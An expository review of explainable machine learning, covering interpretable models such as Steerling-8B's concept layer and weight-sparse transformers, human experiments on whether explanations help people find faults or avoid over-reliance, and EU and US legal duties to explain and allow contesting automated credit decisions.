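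Rudin's evidence for such data is consistent. The three-rule list for Broward County has rates of correct and false alarms similar to those of COMPAS. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and explain it. Interpretable models did just as well on the data, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with an additive model.

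These results come largely from her own projects and from data on crime, credit and infrastructure. They also predate tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables and then apply to new ones, so they can't show whether the gap is still small. It makes sense for a bank to fit an additive model and a rule list to its own data and compare them with the best black box it can build.

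### Steerling-8B

No one has found a short formula that can do what a language model does. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs instead added a concept layer to Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

A concept layer needs labelled concepts, and no existing list covered the range of text that language models learn from. The researchers had another language model attach short tags to 44 million passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a classifier to mark these concepts throughout the training text. The concepts range from broad subjects such as politics to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting.

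Just before Steerling-8B chooses a token, its layers have produced an activation *h*. The concept module splits this into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*

*k* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ and *u* = Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ

Here *k*ᵢ is the strength of named concept *i* and *K*ᵢ its learned direction. The *u*ⱼ and *U*ⱼ belong to about 100,000 further concepts that the model develops during training without labels or names. The remainder *r* is whatever is left over. The final step of a language model is linear, so the score of a possible next token *y* splits in the same way:

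score of *y* = *k*·*W*_y + *u*·*W*_y + *r*·*W*_y

where *W*_y is the list of weights for that token. Suppose the token "loan" has a score of 10, made up of 5 from named concepts such as personal finance, 4 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. A user can then read off exactly how much each concept contributed. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a time.

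The sum is exact, but this alone proves little, because any activation equals any other vector plus a suitable remainder. Even 33,000 meaningless parts could give an exact sum. The size of the remainder and the accuracy of the names matter more. Madsen and colleagues shrink the remainder by randomly switching it off during training and by training the unnamed concepts to represent whatever the named ones miss. A penalty also discourages the named and unnamed parts from representing the same information.

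On average, the two kinds of concept account for 87.6% of the token scores, or 89.3% after the model has learned to follow instructions. The figure for "loan" would be 90%, although only half of its score comes from named concepts. The published percentages therefore don't show how much of a prediction a person could understand. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the remainder, which raises the concepts' share to 100% by definition. They kept the remainder because the model performed much worse without it, which is direct evidence that relying on concepts alone makes the model less capable.

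To check the names, the researchers showed people the words most typical of each concept's passages. For 100 concepts, people found a recognisable idea in 55% of their judgments and incoherence or noise in 17%. In a second test with 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the automatic names at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names of related but wrong concepts. This is good evidence that the names suit the texts, but the study didn't test whether the trained model uses each direction as its name suggests.

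Leakage could make even a well-chosen name incomplete. For example, Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To prevent this, they often replaced the model's own concept values with the correct labels during most of the training, but phased this out before the end so that the model would learn to work without labels. Their measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts then rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. This means the two parts had become less cleanly separated, although the measure doesn't track leakage directly.

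### What the concept layer leaves out

The concept layer shows which concepts supported a token, but not how the rest of the network computed them. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable. If Steerling-8B refuses a loan, its concept scores might show that "credit risk" contributed most, but the calculation that activated "credit risk" would be as opaque as in any other transformer.

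Tracing the model's prediction back to the words of a question still requires an explainer. Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, with the token that marks a hidden word as the reference input. This is a better reference than zeros because the model has learned what that token means. They say that the path from the hidden word to the real one consists of states the model saw in training. That seems overstated, since training either hides a word or shows it and never presents a mixture of the two. The points in between are therefore unlike any training input, as with the applicant who has half a late-payment flag.

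Steerling-8B also comes with a search tool for training texts that resemble its output. The tool measures similarity and doesn't estimate what the model would have output without those texts. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that these texts caused the output.

Adding the layer seems to have reduced performance only slightly. The researchers trained models of many sizes with and without it, covering a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer shifted the relationship between computing power and error by a small, fixed amount, with no sign that the effect grows with size, partly because the list of concepts stays the same while the network grows. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter network, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models with the layer at a disadvantage, which makes the trend for models with the layer look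 steeper than it probably is.

Comparisons with other models are harder to interpret. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with an overall mean of 57.8%. The gap was much wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. Differences in training data and computing power may explain much of this. The tests with and without the concept layer are better evidence of how interpretability affects performance, but they measured prediction error before instruction training, not usefulness to someone asking questions.

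### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers tried to make the layers themselves readable. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has connections to thousands of others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a training method that forces most weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers then remove as much of the network as they can while keeping its ability to do a given task. What remains is the circuit for that task.

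These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller, across simple tasks, than the circuits in dense models with a similar prediction error. When the researchers removed the circuits and left everything else in place, performance on the tasks dropped severely. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary, which is what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure for lists of features. leogao (2025), summarising the work online, emphasises that the circuits are global and don't depend on one input. In contrast, each attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a single prompt.

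*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that making a model's weights sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but the OpenAI researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. Steerling-8B is hundreds of times larger, which it achieves by leaving its layers opaque. The sparse models' layers can be inspected, but the explanations cover only simple behaviour. The OpenAI researchers call their approach "a very ambitious bet" and expect a long path to understanding the most powerful models.

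They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between the two models, so that a computation can pass through some layers of one and some of the other. This again makes the readable model a surrogate, so someone still has to test whether it is faithful to the dense model, even though it may be interpretable by design.

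*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights, the smallest parts of a network, can be interpreted. It covers a sparse model trained on computer code, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an interpretation, a far larger share than in the dense models. The zero weights need no explanation, so most of a sparse network could eventually be open to inspection. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so knowing what it does on one set of texts isn't enough to know what it contributed to a particular answer.

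## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

People use explanations for at least four purposes. A developer may want to find faults in a model, and a customer may want to predict how it would treat a different application. A loan officer has to decide when to rely on the model's recommendation. And a bank may want declined applicants to accept its decisions.

An explanation can serve one of these purposes and work against another. If the applicant's late-payment flag is wrong, an explanation that draws the loan officer's attention to the flag could expose the mistake, but one that persuades the applicant to accept the refusal makes a correction less likely.

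### Finding faults

The best-known evidence that explanations expose faults comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25.

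The study had no control group, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of the change. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, since almost half the students suspected the snow before they saw any explanation.

The same paper tested people without training in machine learning. They compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting":

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on websites about the same subjects |
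|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Many misleading words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on the newsgroup figures would have chosen the worse classifier, but people who saw explanations for a few posts usually chose the better one. In another experiment, other people marked words that the original classifier should ignore. After three rounds, totaling about 11 minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites.

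In these tests, readers could recognise the fault as soon as they saw it, because everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined a harder situation, in which nobody has told the user what to look for. They trained some image classifiers to rely on a planted cue, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Then they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group had a warning about possible misleading cues and the other didn't. These are the median ratings:

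| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The concept scores came from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. Only people who had both the warning and these scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning, which is a little harsh, because heatmaps and concept scores did lower the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 while the sound model stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone with only mild doubts may still use the model.

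Their measurements without human participants suggest why people were unsure. On X-rays with a planted hospital tag, attribution methods often highlighted the tag even when the model didn't rely on it. They were also poor at revealing that a model relied on background blur. A user could therefore reject a sound model or miss a faulty one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still work for cues the user doesn't know about, and proposes a way to score any type of explainer on this. Such a score can show that an explanation contains the clue, but not whether a person would notice it.

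### Predicting what the model will do

Mayne and colleagues tested whether self-explanations help other language models predict a model's answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested people instead in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. For the flats in the main comparison, every version made the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

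In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed significantly more accurately than everyone else. This is the clearest benefit in the study, and it required a model short enough to remember. People who saw the eight-feature formula guessed less accurately than every other group, including those who saw no formula.

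Understanding the model better didn't help people use it. On typical flats, participants would have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them, but those who saw the short formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. They reported 0.25 points more confidence in it on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

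Seeing the formula even made one kind of error harder to correct. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the flat's size, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Although the formula showed why the price was too high, participants who saw it moved further towards that price than those who saw only the output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout.

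Explanations of single predictions can also help with new cases, as anchors did when they showed students when not to guess.

### Deciding when to rely on a prediction

People who work with a fallible model can over-rely on it, by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, by ignoring it when it is right. An explanation should ideally reduce both mistakes. If it only makes people agree with the model more often, it reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

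Accuracy can hide this effect. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *a* people's accuracy in those cases, and *b* their accuracy in the rest. Then

overall accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and explanations raise people's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.96 when the model is right (*a*) but lower it from 0.60 to 0.50 when the model is wrong (*b*). Their overall accuracy is 0.886 with or without explanations, but with explanations they follow many more of the model's mistakes.

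Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in experiments with 1,626 people recruited online. They note that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations mostly where the model was much better than people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. In such tasks, anything that increases people's agreement with the model looks helpful, but letting the model decide alone would be more accurate.

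The study used cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from an American law school entrance exam. Each condition had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. When the interface also highlighted the words that LIME identified as most influential, they were right 88% of the time, not a significant difference. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

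On the beer reviews and exam questions, explaining only the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found those mistakes obvious and then learned to rely on the model less.

The exam questions are the most relevant to explanations that language models write. One of the researchers adapted short explanations from a preparation book or, for wrong options, wrote plausible arguments. A language model can also argue fluently for a wrong answer. But people wrote these texts, so the experiment shows only that readable arguments can have this effect.

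### Doctors and biased predictions

Expertise might be expected to protect against over-reliance. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial that *JAMA* published in 2023 and The Hospitalist describes. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions came from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the participants also saw image explanations. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time, and the predictions changed this as follows:

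| Predictions shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, even though they showed the fault. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a model biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight patients, with an explanation that highlighted body fat. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, another explanation highlighted low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour had expected such obviously irrelevant areas to make clinicians doubt the model. The clinicians were answering an online survey, and might have looked more carefully with a real patient and more time.

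Some medical studies have been more positive, but they often leave out cases the model got wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so explanations that merely persuaded people to agree would also have raised accuracy. In an experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. This experiment was one of only eight studies in the review with a low risk of bias.

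The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

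Some explanations may still help. The meta-analysis combines experiments with different tasks, models and participants, and their results varied enormously. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect whether explanations help only with certain kinds of AI. They found that people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

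In one of these experiments, the AI alone was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird pictures, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may have the least effect on over-reliance among the people who most need help.

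### Why explanations fail to prevent over-reliance

One proposed reason is that people don't engage with explanations, either because they lack motivation or because the explanations are too complicated. Lack of motivation can't be the whole answer. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy above 90% on the reviews, which participants could not earn by copying a model that was right 84% of the time. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, but explanations still didn't help. There is better evidence that complexity is a problem, since the longest formula in the study of flat prices produced the worst results.

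People can also engage with an explanation and draw the wrong lesson from it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (June 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people a price estimation task with AI advice, with or without attributions for each prediction, and looked at cases in which someone gave up a correct first judgment for wrong advice. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But people who saw the system as more transparent also tended to trust the AI's competence more and hold it responsible for the decision, and these tendencies were associated with more mistakes. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people used correct advice to fix their own errors. They assigned the explanations at random, but not people's trust or sense of responsibility, so the evidence for these intermediate steps is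 weaker than evidence from directly comparing the two groups.

Another possibility is that explanations don't reveal errors. This fits the beer reviews well. If a review begins with praise and ends in disappointment, a model that wrongly calls it positive can highlight genuine praise. The explanation is faithful and looks reasonable, but it leaves out the words that show the prediction is wrong. This possibility doesn't fit the trial with clinicians, where the explanations pointed to irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

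The results may differ from those of the wolf and husky study partly because participants had different tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues asked students to judge the classifier, whereas Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose a patient. A clinician who disagrees with a heatmap still has to find the right diagnosis, and may think the model could be right for some other reason.

The effort of checking could also matter. An explanation that a late payment lowered the applicant's score shows the loan officer which record to check, but finding out whether that record is correct may take a phone call. If so, explanations should help most when they make checking much quicker than doing the task from scratch. The experiments here provide only indirect evidence, because none varied the effort of checking by itself. People took about a minute on an exam question and 17 seconds on a review,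 so there was more effort to save on the exam questions, but explanations were no more successful there. Participants probably still had to work through the question to see what was wrong with a plausible argument.

### Designs that did help

The most effective change in the study of flat prices was to warn people that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave this warning to some of the 800 participants in their last experiment. It improved their corrections, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. That disadvantage was also absent in an earlier experiment in which people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. The earlier experiment differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence, but asking a loan officer for an opinion before showing the model's score would be easy to try.

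A warning flags a case where the model is likely to be wrong, whereas an explanation usually gives reasons for the prediction whether it is right or wrong. But a warning requires either a person who knows what makes a case unusual or a second model that can detect it.

Bansal and colleagues showed people explanations for the model's two most likely answers instead of just the top one. In their pilot study, this reduced over-reliance but was less helpful when the model was right. They then showed both explanations only when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

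The choice of which predictions to explain affected how well people found faults. Ribeiro and colleagues' software selected a small set of cases whose explanations covered many important features without repeating each other. People who saw these cases were much better at picking the better newsgroup classifier than people who saw random ones. The type of explanation may matter too. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactual images led to better understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. But trust and satisfaction aren't evidence that people made better decisions.

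### Accepting an unfavourable decision

Explanations have a clearer effect on acceptance. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, summarises an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third read no explanation.

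On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with a process explanation and to 4.33 with an outcome explanation.

The explanations may not have given people a good reason to trust the court more. A general account of how an AI works is the same for a correct ruling and a mistaken one, so litigants can't use it to judge whether their own case went wrong. Yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an account of the particular recommendation did (0.93 points). The reported results also don't distinguish between correct and incorrect rulings, so although explanations made people more accepting, we can't tell whether people became better at recognising which rulings to accept.

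The researchers attribute the increase mainly to people's sense that the court respected them, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Feeling respected is a reasonable ground for thinking that a court treats people well, but it isn't evidence that the ruling is right. In two related experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, and that making the AI's decisions more interpretable narrowed the gap. Much of the perceived advantage of human judges came from beliefs about how accurate and thorough they are, and an explanation can change such beliefs without making the judge more accurate.

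The best explanation for a declined loan applicant would sometimes make an appeal more likely. An applicant who is told "We subtracted your debt a second time because of late payments" has a reason to object if they have always paid on time, and a reason not to if they have paid late. A trial could test whether explanations lead to appropriate acceptance by giving some participants a correct record and others a mistaken one. If they do, explanations should reduce appeals in the first group and increase them in the second.

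## Do explainers meet the legal duty to give reasons?

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. The customer, called CK in the court papers, had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know why she had failed the check.

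The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this law by neither giving CK this information nor adequately explaining why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce the ruling didn't know what the company had to do in practice, so in 2022 it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered on 27 February 2025.

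### What the court required

The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used and how.

The words "actually applied" suggest that the court wants a faithful explanation, one that describes what the model did, and not just a plausible one. Although a language model's self-explanation would be easy to send, it would be hard to defend as faithful.

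Sending the algorithm isn't enough either, because the court doesn't consider that concise and intelligible. This is obvious for a neural network with millions of parameters, but it also makes sense for the loan formula. The declined applicant can see that the bank has recorded a late payment if the formula is filled in with their own figures, but not from the formula alone.

The CJEU added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. This sounds much like a counterfactual, such as "With a debt of 15 instead of 20, we would have approved your loan." But the court offered this as one possibility, and the loan example wouldn't meet the main requirement by itself because it doesn't mention income or late payments.

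Dun & Bradstreet had also cited trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information for this reason has to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore never see parts of the explanation. National law can't deny access to trade secrets as a general rule.

### Other duties, and when they apply

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring, which matters when one company calculates the score and another refuses the contract. The rules may still not apply when a loan officer really weighs the score against other information.

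Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it also covers decisions that people make using a system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

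It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation began on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards (public authorities have until August 2030 to comply). A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't yet apply to its current scoring system, and may not apply even after December 2027.

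The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should also determine what counts as a meaningful explanation under the AI Act. The wording of the two laws overlaps less than BEUC suggests, but the Act's preamble supports its main point. According to the preamble, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked, and to give reasons when they refuse to provide one.

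For loans, Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) is more specific. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. These rights apply even if only part of the assessment is automated, so a bank can't avoid the duty to explain by having a loan officer approve the result.

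In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require lenders to give declined applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. "Your score was too low" doesn't count as a specific reason. But the lender can name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Because these duties come from the statute and the regulation, they would remain even if an agency withdrew its guidance about AI.

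### Matching explainers to the duties

None of these laws prescribes a particular explainer. The outputs below seem the most suitable:

| Duty | Output that could help | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: meaningful information about the logic | The applicant's data, with attributions and a counterfactual | Most of how a complex model combines the data |
| AI Act: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The features with the largest attributions | What the loan officer did with the score |
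| Consumer Credit Directive: the logic and risks of the processing | Attributions, or an anchor | How often the model is wrong about such applicants |
| US law: specific principal reasons | The features with the largest attributions | How much each feature would have to change |

A US notice based on the original Shapley values would list debt and late payments as the reasons, which would alert an applicant who has always paid on time to a possible error. It would leave out income, even though a raise could also have led to approval.

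"With a debt of 15, we would have approved your loan", by contrast, gives the applicant a clear target but leaves out the late-payment record. An applicant whose late-payment flag is wrong might pay off 5 thousand of debt when a phone call to correct the record would have been enough.

The AI Act also requires the bank to say whether the loan officer followed the score, ignored it or looked at nothing else. No explainer can show this, so the bank has to provide that information.

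### An error somewhere nearby

Recourse leaves the original decision in place, whereas contesting a decision means showing that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explainers provide too little evidence for contestation.

They judge decisions by the decision maker's own standards. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose probability of repaying, given their true features, is above 50%. A refusal is wrong if the applicant's probability is above 50%, whatever the model estimated. Knowing whether the applicant would have repaid would be even better, but nobody can observe that when the bank decides.

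Legal scholars have suggested that an explanation exposes a wrong decision when the explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such conflicts. A counterfactual may show that the model treats two nearly identical people differently. LIME may show that a higher income lowers someone's chances. An anchor may show that the model declines people because of facts that should have been enough for approval. They prove that, even when the common-sense rule is correct, these conflicts show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. For LIME and anchors, even this requires extra conditions. For example, LIME's surrogate has to fit the model well enough. The error LIME reveals may also be in an estimated probability and not affect any decision.

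In a slightly adjusted version of their example, applicants have a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, and their true probability of repaying equals *x*. The model instead estimates 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. The bank approves anyone with an estimate above 50%:

| *x* | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Decline | Decline |
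| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Decline | Approve |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that the bank would have approved someone at 0.26. They rightly object that such similar people should get the same decision. But the bank's mistake is approving someone at 0.26, so if it corrected that, it would decline both.

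LIME has a similar problem at 0.60, where it correctly reports that the model's estimate falls as *x* rises. The true probability rises, so the model is faulty, but the approval is correct, and so is every other decision within 0.1 of this case.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict of this kind in German credit data. Their model declined someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, which most people would find absurd. The model was a decision tree that the researchers had allowed to grow without limit, and it was right only 68% of the time. This low accuracy is a better reason to distrust the tree than one strange counterfactual. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the people in the data were good credit risks.

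The proofs cover only what a conflict can guarantee, so a conflict could still be evidence that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues accept a conflict as a starting point for a complaint, but consider it a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision maker to change its mind: incorrect data, relevant facts that the model did not use, and conflicting predictions from equally good models.

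Incorrect data is the simplest ground for contesting a refusal. If the declined applicant can prove that they have never paid late, the loan formula gives them 60 points instead of 40. To defend the refusal, the bank would then have to doubt its own formula. Applicants need to see the data the bank used to find such errors, and Freiesleben and colleagues also want them to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

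In one of their examples, a student accused of cheating can show earlier drafts of the essay, which are not in the model's data. Similarly, the loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. The researchers prove that using more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the models use it optimally. In practice, though, the bank has no model that includes the job contract. The applicant has to argue that the contract raises their probability of repaying enough to change the decision, and the outcome depends on negotiation.

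The third kind of evidence comes from a Rashomon set, here a set of equally good models that differ only in training choices such as the random seed. If the bank picked its model at random from this set, then

probability of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that decline)

Suppose four of ten models approve the applicant and six decline. Whichever decision is correct, at least four models are wrong, so a randomly chosen model has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

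This doesn't mean the refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the correct decision, all six models that declined were right. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason for a person to review the case again, but it seems too weak to justify reversing the decision automatically. Agreement doesn't prove the decision correct either, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

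Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. It gives them the right to express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts, and under its preamble companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling clearly supports a right to know which data the company used. A right to learn what decisions other models would have produced is much more speculative, and it would require companies to train and check those models. The researchers respond that if a company can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions.

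### Letting applicants choose the question

A complaint doesn't have to prove that a decision was wrong to trigger a review. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask only for evidence of a serious possibility of error. Counterfactuals are more useful under that standard than they would be if proof were required, but only if people get the right ones.

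Discrimination is the clearest case. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, whose nearest counterfactual is that he would have been hired with one more year of experience. The employer would also have hired him if he were white. This second counterfactual is useless as career advice but gives him strong grounds for a complaint. Software designed for recourse would normally leave it out.

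Checking one feature at a time isn't enough. A model might reject a woman who isn't white and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. With *n* such yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, so five features need 31 counterfactuals.

Some complaints also depend on knowledge that only the person has. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient, Yaojun, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would have a low risk if he weren't vegan. This makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see why the general pattern doesn't apply to him, but only because he knows he has the condition and how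 it affects iron levels.

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find incorrect data. If a bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income, the applicant will notice the error only if the counterfactual includes that ratio. Huang and Grote recommend instead showing people their records and asking them to confirm that the data are correct.

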